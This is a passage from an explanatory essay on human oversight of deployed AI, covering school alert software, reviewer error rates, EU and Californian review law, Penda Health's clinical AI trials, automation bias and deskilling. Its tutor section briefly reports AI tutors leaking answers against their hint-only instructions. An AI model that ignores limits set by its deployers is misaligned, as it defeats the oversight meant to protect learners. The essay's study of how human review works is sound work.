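Schools already use software that hands cases to staff. Gaggle, a US company, scans pupils' school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence and other risks. In Lawrence, Kansas, its software alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework, according to an Associated Press analysis published by Fortune (2025). In one case, staff called photography students to the principal's office because the software had flagged suspected nudity.

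A high proportion of false alarms is normal when the problem being detected is rare. Suppose software scans 100,000 documents, 100 of which show real distress. If it catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, staff receive 90 real alerts and 999 false ones. The proportion of false alarms in Lawrence was much lower, perhaps because people had already removed some. Gaggle says trained staff check flagged material before a school sees it, although a lawsuit in Lawrence alleges that outside contractors do this work, according to the AI Incident Database.

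If one alert in three is real, the alerts are worth having on average as long as missing a pupil in distress is more than twice as bad as a needless alert. Most people would say it is far worse than that. But a needless alert can do more harm than wasting staff time, because a pupil who has had to explain a short story to the principal may stop writing honestly. The district could exclude homework, which would remove about one alert in six, but pupils also disclose trouble in essays. The Lawrence figures also don't show how many distressed pupils the software missed. Companies rarely publish their false alarm rates, so schools have to record the outcome of each alert themselves.

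### What the receiving person needs

Suppose an employer replaces its payroll helpline with an AI assistant. A warehouse worker who is missing two shifts' pay asks for a person, gets a link to an article on reading payslips, asks again and gives up. If the employer counts every conversation that ends without a handover as resolved, his case raises the assistant's resolution rate and is never counted as an error. The employer would notice the problem only if it counted how many workers asked for a person, how many reached one and how long they waited.

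Whoever receives the case needs the full conversation, including any advice the AI gave, because a summary may leave out an important detail. For example, a nurse who doesn't know that the AI suggested waiting until Monday can't correct that advice.

The person who receives the case also needs to know why the AI handed it over. A counsellor who is told "Pupil wrote that she can't face going home" can start at once, but if she is told only "risk score 0.82", she has to read everything to find out what the software detected. The reason also shows which rule or threshold to change if the handover was unnecessary.

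Finally, whoever receives a case needs enough time and the authority to act. Lawrence's alerts come to about six per school day. At 20 minutes each, somebody would spend two hours a day reading them before helping any pupils. Pupils also write at night, and if nobody opens the mailbox until morning, a child is left alone with a chatbot that has stopped helping. The software should keep a case open until a named person accepts it, and try someone else if nobody does. Meanwhile, it should tell the pupil truthfully whether anyone has seen her message and whom she can call now.

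## When a person checking the AI catches its errors

Handover removes only the cases that a person or rule recognises as unsuitable. The AI's other mistakes stay in its drafts, summaries and recommendations. Premise 5 is that people catch these errors and keep the skill to do so. Loss of skill is a separate problem, and even a fully skilled reviewer can miss many errors.

### Approval, sampling and the power to intervene

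Organisations use the phrase "human in the loop" for arrangements that protect people to very different degrees. With prior approval, nothing takes effect until a person accepts it, as when a doctor signs a drafted letter. This can prevent harm, but the reviewer has to keep pace with the software. With sampling, as in the last phase of Utah's agreement with Doctronic, a person later checks some of what the system did. This can stop the system from repeating a mistake but usually comes too late for the patient or pupil already affected. Other arrangements only let a person override or stop the system, without requiring them to look at any particular output. A teacher whose 30 pupils use a homework helper can switch it off, but will do so only if something draws her attention to a bad answer.

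Even prior approval doesn't always reduce errors. Suppose an assistant drafts 1,000 replies to patients and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong drafts removes ten errors. If she also "corrects" 1% of the 980 good drafts into bad ones, she adds about ten, and the patients are no better off. In general, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches and puts right, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she spoils. Review reduces errors only if

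*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

As the AI improves, *e* falls and the condition becomes harder to meet. A reviewer who was useful when one draft in five was wrong may do as much harm as good when only one in fifty is wrong, even though she is no worse at her job.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to check a draft's content as well as its fluency. A doctor with ten minutes to review 40 drafts has 15 seconds for each, which is enough to spot an absurd sentence but not a missing test result.

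A person checking the AI also needs information that doesn't come from the AI. A doctor who saw the patient can compare the draft note with her own memory of the visit. A colleague who signs the note for her can only judge whether it sounds plausible, unless he listens to the recording.

A competent reviewer can do the task herself, or at least recognise a bad result. She also needs the authority to reject it. If accepting a recommendation takes one click, but rejecting it requires a written explanation and a conversation with a manager, staff will accept some recommendations they doubt.

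A reviewer who has all of this can still show automation bias and accept a suggestion that the evidence contradicts. Agreeing with the machine isn't a bias in itself, because the machine is often right. To measure the bias, researchers have to compare how often people make a mistake after wrong advice with how often they make it without advice. Few studies make that comparison, so many published figures on how often people "follow" AI are hard to interpret.

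### Human review in European and Californian law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

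Neither article sets a minimum time per case, and for most systems neither requires a person to approve each output. The main exception is software that identifies people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Two people normally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For hiring or exam software, an employer or school could probably comply with Article 14 by giving someone a well-designed power to intervene.

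Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's No Robo Bosses Act on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. The act bars employers from relying solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses.

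The employer may not use output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The output therefore fails unless the reviewer finds support for it, whereas in most approval steps a reviewer with no opinion lets it through. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. If the reviewer finds in the employee's file that the employee was on protected leave, the employer can't use the flag to dismiss her.

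The Act doesn't define "primarily", so an employer can argue that the software was only one of several considerations and that nobody had to corroborate its output. The Act also lets the reviewer use the same data as the software. If the timecards are wrong, a manager who checks the flag against them will wrongly confirm it. The employee knows whether she was at work, but the employer doesn't have to tell her that it relied primarily on an automated system, or describe the data about her that the system used if she asks, until it announces its decision.

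The Act doesn't cover hiring, though the version Newsom vetoed in 2025 did. The state labour commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce it, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that a separate law, AB 1979, bars clinics and hospitals from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

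### Whether review rules legitimise bad systems

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks such rules can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that people mostly can't do what the rules expect of them, because they defer to bad recommendations and override good ones. Green argues that the rules still reassure the public and officials, so agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have had to reject. He adds that the reviewer tends to take the blame for the system's failures. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he wants it to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and that the proposed oversight works.

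A weak check is better than none if the agency would have used the system anyway. If a reviewer catches four errors in ten, four people are better off. But if the agency would have rejected the system without the promise of review, the right comparison is with having no system, and the six errors that get through result from the rule.

A person who can reconsider a decision may have value even if she catches few errors, because an employee with protected leave can explain the leave to her. That is a good reason to give employees a right of appeal, but it doesn't show that the employer's own check will find the mistake before the employee complains.

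A stronger reply is that people's ability to oversee a system varies with whether they or the software decides first, how often the software interrupts them, and what their managers reward. Green's remedy allows for this, since an agency could meet his standard by testing its review process. His argument therefore counts against untested review, not against review in general. Few organisations have tested their review process, but a network of clinics in Nairobi has produced three studies of how its staff respond to one AI system.

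### Harmful advice in sixteen Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a private company, runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently after three years of training and a supervised year. In February 2024, Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its patient records. When a clinician clicked a button and chose the kind of feedback she wanted, OpenAI's GPT-4o commented on the case.

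*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined the use of one such system in 16 clinics between July and September 2024. Clinicians used the tool in 47% of 78,366 consultations. A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of those consultations, comparing the clinician's first note, the AI's advice and the final note.

The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%) and rated 37 of them as major safety concerns. The most common problem was an inappropriate medicine. Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 encounters (58%), fully in 25 and partly in 42. They did not act on it in the other 48. Follow-up reviews found no adverse patient outcomes from the advice.

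The figures are easier to compare when scaled to 1,000 encounters in which a clinician consulted the AI.

| What the panel found | Encounters per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The AI gave harmful advice | 78 |
| The clinician adopted harmful advice, at least partly | 46 |
| The AI's advice led the clinician to remove a risk from the first note, at least partly | 80 |
| The AI gave helpful advice, but the clinician kept a risky plan | 246 |

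Sivanathan and colleagues cite this study as evidence that clinicians did not reliably catch the AI's failures. The table supports this, since clinicians failed to stop more than half of the harmful advice. But the larger failure was that they underused good advice, the opposite of automation bias. For every harmful recommendation they adopted, they left about five helpful ones unused, each time keeping a risky plan in place.

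Agweyu and colleagues note that clinicians followed 58% of harmful advice but only 22% of beneficial advice. Clinicians keeping their original plans, rather than being drawn to bad advice, could explain at least part of this difference. When the researchers later audited the cases that the panel had rated as major, most turned out to be omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then left her prescription unchanged would count as having adopted harmful advice, while one who did the same after good advice would count as having ignored it.

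Some of those clinicians would have made the same mistake with no AI at all, so the 58% does not measure automation bias. The audit does not explain everything either. It covered only the major cases, and the researchers describe one encounter in which a clinician followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic. The study also had no control group, and one evaluator gave ten of the 37 major ratings.

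The results also bear on Green's argument. If the alternative was care without AI, a simple count favours the tool, which removed a risk in 80 encounters, while clinicians let its harmful advice through in 46. That count leaves out how severe each risk was. The favourable result also depends heavily on how safe the clinicians' first notes were, and the panel found safety concerns in 37% of them. In a clinic whose first notes were much safer, the AI would have had less to correct, and the same weak review of its advice could have left patients worse off.

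### How Penda redesigned the tool

Penda found in its own audits that clinicians often disregarded correct advice. In January 2025 it introduced a second version of the software, which Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested in 15 clinics in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Clinicians no longer had to ask for feedback, because the software sent the notes so far to GPT-4o each time they finished a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. The model returned green, yellow or red. Green meant no concern and appeared as a tick. Yellow appeared as a bell that the clinician could open or ignore. Red meant a safety-critical problem and produced a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, after which she could change her plan or keep it.

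Much of the work was deciding when to run the check and what should trigger a red alert. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward changing it. Early versions also raised red alerts for every gap in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinicians' work too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. During the first month, the software became slow when many clinicians used it at once, and engineers had to bring the average response time below three seconds.

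Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult. The published abstract lists 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. From March 1 to April 18, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is one diagnostic error avoided in about every 18 visits and one treatment error avoided in about every 14.

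If the 13% reduction equals one visit in 14, the treatment error rate fell from roughly 57% to 49%. By the panel's standards, about half of the visits still contained a treatment error with the AI running. Those standards are uncertain, because when two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance. OpenAI also funded the study, helped to write it and selected the raters.

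The change over time is the most useful result for anyone designing a review step. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first weeks, it was 35–40% among clinicians who could see the alerts and about the same among colleagues whose software ran silently. A pop-up that clinicians had to acknowledge made almost no difference by itself. Penda then appointed respected colleagues as coaches, discussed real cases in training sessions, and told clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other. In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors had been 6% and 4%, too small to distinguish from chance.

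These methods can discourage independent judgement. The measure counted a clinician who had good reason to disagree in the same way as one who hadn't read the alert. In the survey, one clinician complained that the tool gave a red alert for injections even after the notes recorded that the patient vomited everything. A clinician in that position could improve their rank by dropping a justified injection. Penda left the final decision with its staff, but ranking them on unresolved alerts put pressure on them not to overrule the tool.

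Relying on the green tick is also risky. The physicians found an error in 34% of visits where the final signal for treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The colours are therefore informative, but a clinician who treats green as approval will be wrong in about one in three of the visits marked green. For the choice of tests, the colours had no clear relation to the error rate.

Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. The extra time was concentrated in visits with many alerts, which suggests that clinicians spent it dealing with the alerts.

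One infant's death shows why deployers need to know whether reviewers see the software's alerts. In the first month, the infant came to a Penda clinic with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending that the clinician reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen them, because red alerts were not yet reliably visible and Penda wasn't yet recording acknowledgements.

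### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

Although the notes contained fewer errors, Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in how patients felt eight days later. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test between April and July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the redesigned tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

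Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't show a benefit. The results make a large effect in either direction unlikely, but they can't rule out rare harms, because detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

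The notes did improve, with reviewers more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. Many of the errors AI Consult prevents may concern illnesses that clear up within two weeks anyway. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so it may have had less room for improvement than other clinics.

The trial also examined how clinicians responded to the tool's most serious warnings. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, so they did not fully act on at least 723 pieces of sound advice. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases.

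Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial used no incentives or enforcement to get clinicians to act on alerts. This may partly explain the weak response, although the two studies measured different things. Either way, a hospital that buys such a tool and simply switches it on should expect results closer to the trial's.

### Reviewing what the AI proposes first

At Penda, the clinician writes a plan before the software comments on it. Most assistants in clinics, schools and offices instead produce a draft or recommendation first, which a person then reviews. The reviewer has no plan of her own to defend, so she is more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it is good or bad.

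In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave doctors trained in using AI written cases with advice from a language model. For one group, the researchers planted errors in the advice on some cases. That group scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group given correct advice, so training alone didn't protect them. Because the comparison group received correct advice rather than none, the difference in scores combines the harm from wrong advice with any benefit from correct advice. If the correct advice helped, the difference overstates automation bias.

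In a 2025 University of Washington experiment, Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked people to choose between equally qualified job applicants of different races, with and without AI recommendations. Participants showed little preference between the groups on their own, but largely followed recommendations that favoured one race. The researchers recruited participants online, and a professional recruiter with an hour for each vacancy might resist more. A recruiter would still struggle to detect the bias by reviewing recommendations one by one, because each looks reasonable on its own and the preference is visible only across many decisions. To find it, an employer has to compare outcomes across all applicants.

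A British classroom trial from the same year is more encouraging. Google's LearnLM model drafted replies to pupils stuck on maths problems on the Eedi learning platform, and a human tutor could approve, edit or rewrite each reply before the pupil saw it. Tutors approved most drafts with little or no change, and the pupils did at least as well as those who had a human tutor alone. The tutors were well placed to review the drafts because the messages were short, they knew the subject and could see the pupil's work, and they could rewrite a message in seconds.

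However, a high approval rate could mean either that the drafts were good or that the tutors stopped reading closely after the first few dozen. No pupils in the trial received unreviewed drafts, so the results can't show how much of the safety came from the tutors and how much from the model.

### Designs that make review work

For important judgements, the reviewer should record her own view before she sees the AI's. A recruiter could score a CV, then see the software's score, and reconsider only if the two differ by a lot. This removes most of the tendency to defer to the AI, but the recruiter still has to read every CV, so most of the time saving is lost. The method therefore suits decisions such as dismissals and diagnoses better than routine correspondence. It also doesn't stop reviewers from ignoring the AI when it is right. Penda's clinicians decided first and then often ignored sound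 warnings, so a second person should look at any serious disagreements that remain.

When the AI has to draft first, the deployer can still give the reviewer information from a source other than the AI. Source links like those at Saint-Luc make a false statement quick to check but don't reveal an omission. To catch omissions, a hospital could have ordinary software list every abnormal result from the past month that the summary doesn't mention. The doctor could then read a short list instead of searching the whole record.

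Alerts work best when they are few and arrive before the reviewer has committed to a decision in front of a patient or colleague. The deployer should record whether she opened each alert, ask for a brief reason when she overrides a serious one, and have a senior colleague judge a sample of those reasons. The clinician with the vomiting patient would then get credit for correctly overriding the alert, and the deployer would learn that the alert needs fixing.

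A deployer can test whether review works by planting known errors among the real drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch, using software that withdraws any planted draft before it can reach a patient or pupil. If reviewers catch 80 of 100, their true rate for errors of that kind probably lies between 71% and 87%. If the AI gets 2% of drafts wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those, about 0.4% of all drafts would go out with an error, and the deployer can decide whether that is acceptable. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, including omissions, or the test will overstate how many errors reviewers catch. The deployer should also count how many good drafts reviewers make worse.

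An approval rate can't replace a test with planted errors. If tutors approve 95% of messages but catch only a fifth of the planted errors, the school should give them fewer messages to check, restrict the AI to easier topics, or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

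## Limiting help so that learners and staff keep their skills

Planting errors tests whether reviewers catch mistakes now, but not whether they could still catch them after years of working with AI, or whether trainees will ever learn to. A deployer can protect that skill, the second half of premise 5, by limiting how much the AI helps.

Restricting what an assistant can access does not protect the skills of the people who use it. A homework helper with tightly restricted access can still defeat the purpose of an exercise by answering it correctly, because the school doesn't need the answer and wants the pupil to be able to work it out. A hospital does need answers, but a doctor who gets them from software every day may gradually lose the ability to tell when they are wrong.

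### Performance, learning and loss of skill

Performance with the tool is how well someone does while the AI is available. Learning is a gain in what they can do on their own, so researchers have to measure it without the AI. Loss of skill is a decline in an ability the person already had, so detecting it also requires a measurement from before they started using the AI.

A pupil who gets 18 of 20 fraction problems right with a helper has performed well but may have learned nothing. Deployers can easily overlook this, because no later test will show a decline in a skill she never had. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that the usage data companies collect mostly show people applying skills they already have, and give little evidence of whether newcomers are learning them. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale.

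### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly 1,000 pupils different kinds of help with mathematics and then tested them without it. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran in autumn 2023 in about fifty classrooms of a large high school, where pupils in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions.

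The researchers randomly assigned groups of pupils to three conditions. Some groups practised with GPT Base, which worked like the standard ChatGPT of the time. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had input from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The rest had only textbooks and other traditional resources.

During practice, pupils' grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. In the exam that followed, where nobody had AI, the GPT Base pupils got grades 17% lower than pupils who had practised without AI. The GPT Tutor pupils did about as well as that group.

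*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which compares such trials, reports that GPT Base pupils scored 0.19 standard deviations below the control group on the exam, and GPT Tutor pupils 0.01 below. If scores follow a bell curve, the average GPT Base pupil would rank about 42nd from the bottom among 100 pupils who had practised without AI, instead of 50th, which is a real but moderate loss for four sessions.

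Bastani and colleagues attribute the harm from GPT Base to pupils using it as a "crutch". GPT Tutor's hints largely removed this harm, but the 127% improvement in practice led to no measurable improvement in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have concluded that GPT Tutor more than doubled what pupils could do. The trial therefore supports restricting a chatbot that pupils will use anyway, but gives much less reason to introduce one. It also covers only one school and a 2023 model. Current models make fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so copying from them gives pupils more correct answers, but their hints may also be better.

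A structured AI tutor has done better in university physics. In a randomised crossover study by Kestin and colleagues (2025), each student learned some material with the tutor and some in class. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) reports that immediate learning gains were higher with the tutor, even though the class sessions used active learning, in which students solve problems instead of listening to a lecture.

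The physics result is compatible with the Turkish one because Kestin's tutor replaced a lesson and taught new material, whereas GPT Tutor helped with exercises that pupils could also have done alone. Neither trial shows what students remembered months later. The British trial in which human tutors approved a model's messages does not show this either, and *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) acknowledges that measuring lasting gains would take a different approach.

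### Programmers learning a new library

Adults at work face a similar problem to the pupils when they have to learn something while finishing a task. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

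The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The gap of 17 percentage points is about a quarter of the higher score, so it isn't comparable to the 17% in Turkey, which is a relative difference. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance, but four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did.

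The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer needs to find mistakes in AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more about errors because they made more of them and had to fix them. Programmers with seven or more years of experience also scored lower with AI.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

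| How the programmer used the AI | Number | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
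| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Programmers who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 points higher. If asking only about concepts caused the higher scores, an employer could protect learning with little loss of time. But the groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so those who asked about concepts may have been better at learning new libraries to begin with.

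Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) adds that a quiz taken minutes after the task may not predict long-term skill. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so the main finding runs against its commercial interest. The company expects agents that write whole programs to have a larger effect, because their users have even less to work out, but this experiment didn't test them.

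### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that AI can erode an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The AI was specialised image software that marks suspected growths on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 and set it to switch on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

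*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before and the three months after doctors began using it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. The average number of advanced adenomas found per patient did not change, so doctors seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous growths.

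The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other factors could explain the fall in the detection rate. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, makes this objection in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). One possible factor is workload, since busier doctors may look less carefully. The study counted 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal changes and time trends to the possible causes. Its search found no other study with direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using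 AI.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of patients before they had the AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had it. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which was no better than at the start after adjusting for differences between patients.

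The Polish study measured doctors who were alternating between working with and without the AI, while the Norwegian study measured doctors who had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after the AI is gone. An earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is marking it, and that habit could carry over to the next day's unaided examination and fade later. Alternatively, Norway's experienced doctors may never have relied on the AI, since it didn't raise their detection rate even when it was on.

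Norway's result is also less reassuring than it looks, because the range for the experienced doctors still includes a fall of about five points. Budzyń and his co-authors have since described their study as hypothesis-generating. The risk is plausible enough to justify a hospital checking for it, though nobody has yet established how large it is or how long it lasts.

### How to build a limit on help

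Suppose a pupil asks a restricted AI tutor for 2/3 + 1/4. The tutor first asks her to try. If she writes 3/7, she has added the tops and the bottoms, so the tutor asks whether thirds and quarters are pieces of the same size. If that doesn't help, it suggests cutting both into twelfths. It shows the full working only after another attempt, and then sets a similar problem for her to do alone. In programming, the tutor in *EduGuard* (2026) often asks students to trace a loop, predict an output or explain why a condition failed.

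AI tutors told to give only hints sometimes reveal the answer. EduGuard tested other tutors on programming questions and recorded answer leakage of 22.7% for one built on GPT-4o-mini and 25.4% for one built on Llama. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer models may follow their instructions better.

Software can enforce part of the limit. If the school has the worksheet's answers on file, a filter can block any reply containing the correct answer, 11/12, until the pupil has submitted an attempt. The filter would also have to recognise "eleven twelfths", and it would still let through "8/12 + 3/12", which leaves the pupil almost nothing to do. Essays have no answer on file, so the school depends on its instruction to the assistant and on teachers reading some of the conversations.

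A tutor can also withhold too much help. A pupil who gets a fourth hint she doesn't understand is wasting her time, and a fixed rule against giving answers leaves her stuck. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) reports no known earlier study of whether restricted tutors adapt their help when a student stays stuck. After several failed attempts, a school could let the tutor show a worked example of a different problem and alert the teacher to the step that caused the trouble.

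Even a small obstacle may change how often people ask AI for help. In the logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants used AI more when it was easier to access, which supports requiring an attempt before the answer appears. Participants who requested help also did worse after the researchers took the AI away. This doesn't prove that asking caused the lower scores, because people who find puzzles hard may ask for more help.

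Employers have less reason to withhold answers because they pay staff to produce them, but they can decide when staff work without AI. A new programmer using an unfamiliar library could write her first component herself and ask the assistant only about concepts. Some products have settings for this, such as the learning mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and Study Mode in ChatGPT.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the Polish study's title, recommend scheduled periods in which clinicians do routine work or simulations with the AI off. They also want hospitals to separately track performance with and without AI. Small numbers make such tracking difficult. A doctor who does 100 unaided colonoscopies and finds adenomas in 28 could have a true detection rate from about 19% to 37%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in the Polish study,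 a hospital would need around 820 unaided examinations in each period. It would therefore have to pool its doctors' results, or test individuals on recorded examinations where it already knows the correct findings.

### England's standards for AI products in schools

England has turned several of these ideas into official guidance. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), updated on January 19, describes what AI products should do to count as safe in schools and colleges. It is mainly for suppliers, but schools can also use it when choosing a product.

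In a new section on cognitive development, the department expects products for learners not to give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. They should start with hints or partial steps, ask the learner for input, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. Switching from coaching to a mode where solutions are easier to get, such as a writing aid, should require teacher approval or at least some effort. The department allows exceptions in specific cases, such as reviewing earlier material.

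Products should also detect and report when learners hand their thinking over to the system. Signs include clicking a button to reveal the solution, pasting text into an answer box and accepting a suggestion that fills in most of the answer. Teachers should see how often this happens and how long each pupil uses the product. When a pupil reaches a hard time limit, only a teacher or administrator can reset it.

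The Turkish trial supports the department's preference for hints, but it tested several safeguards together, so it can't show which ones mattered. The learning experiments described here don't offer comparable support for the time limits. Relying on the signs of offloading will also mean wrongly suspecting a pupil who drafts her essay in a word processor and pastes it in, and missing one who retypes an answer from her phone.

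"Genuine attempt" is hard to define as well. A pupil who types "7" just to unlock the solution has technically made an attempt. A product could require a relevant first step, but some pupils can't produce one, and those pupils most need an explanation. The department is working with the University of Oxford to collect examples of what the standards mean in practice, according to AIEOU's *Call for Submissions*.

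Davies (2026) notes in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many of the additions to the standards reflect students' comments in a consultation. He suspects that many tools now in schools won't yet meet these additions. If he is right, schools shouldn't assume that a product on sale complies, but they can use the standards as a list of questions for suppliers.

### When pupils open another tool

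A restricted tutor can't stop pupils from getting answers elsewhere. A pupil who wants the answer to 2/3 + 1/4 can type the problem into an ordinary chatbot on her phone, where her teacher's settings and the attempt counter don't apply. Many students want only the answer. In a survey of college students in science and engineering subjects cited in *Examining Variation*, 46% used AI as a shortcut to answers and 54% used it to support their own reasoning.

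Shen and Tamkin had trouble stopping people from using AI when told not to, even among adults in paid research. In their first pilot, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform, where screen recordings let them confirm that nobody was cheating. A school can't reasonably record children's screens at home, so homework completed under a "no AI" rule is poor evidence of what a pupil can do.

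This also limits what schools can infer from the Turkish result. GPT Tutor did no measurable harm in classroom sessions, but at home some of the same pupils might have used an unrestricted chatbot instead and been harmed as much as the GPT Base group.

Schools can have pupils do the most important work in class and test it without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website that doesn't enforce any restriction on AI. It argues that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work when only one has learned from it, and that banning AI in contests helps to show which one. A short test in class could likewise show whether pupils have learned from their homework. It would have to come well before the final exam, so that the teacher has time to help a pupil who can't, for example, add fractions.

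Pupils also have less reason to leave a tutor that helps them. If many abandon it after the second hint, the school should probably loosen the limit, because a worked example in the approved tool teaches more than a bare answer from elsewhere.

### Skills that people may not need to keep

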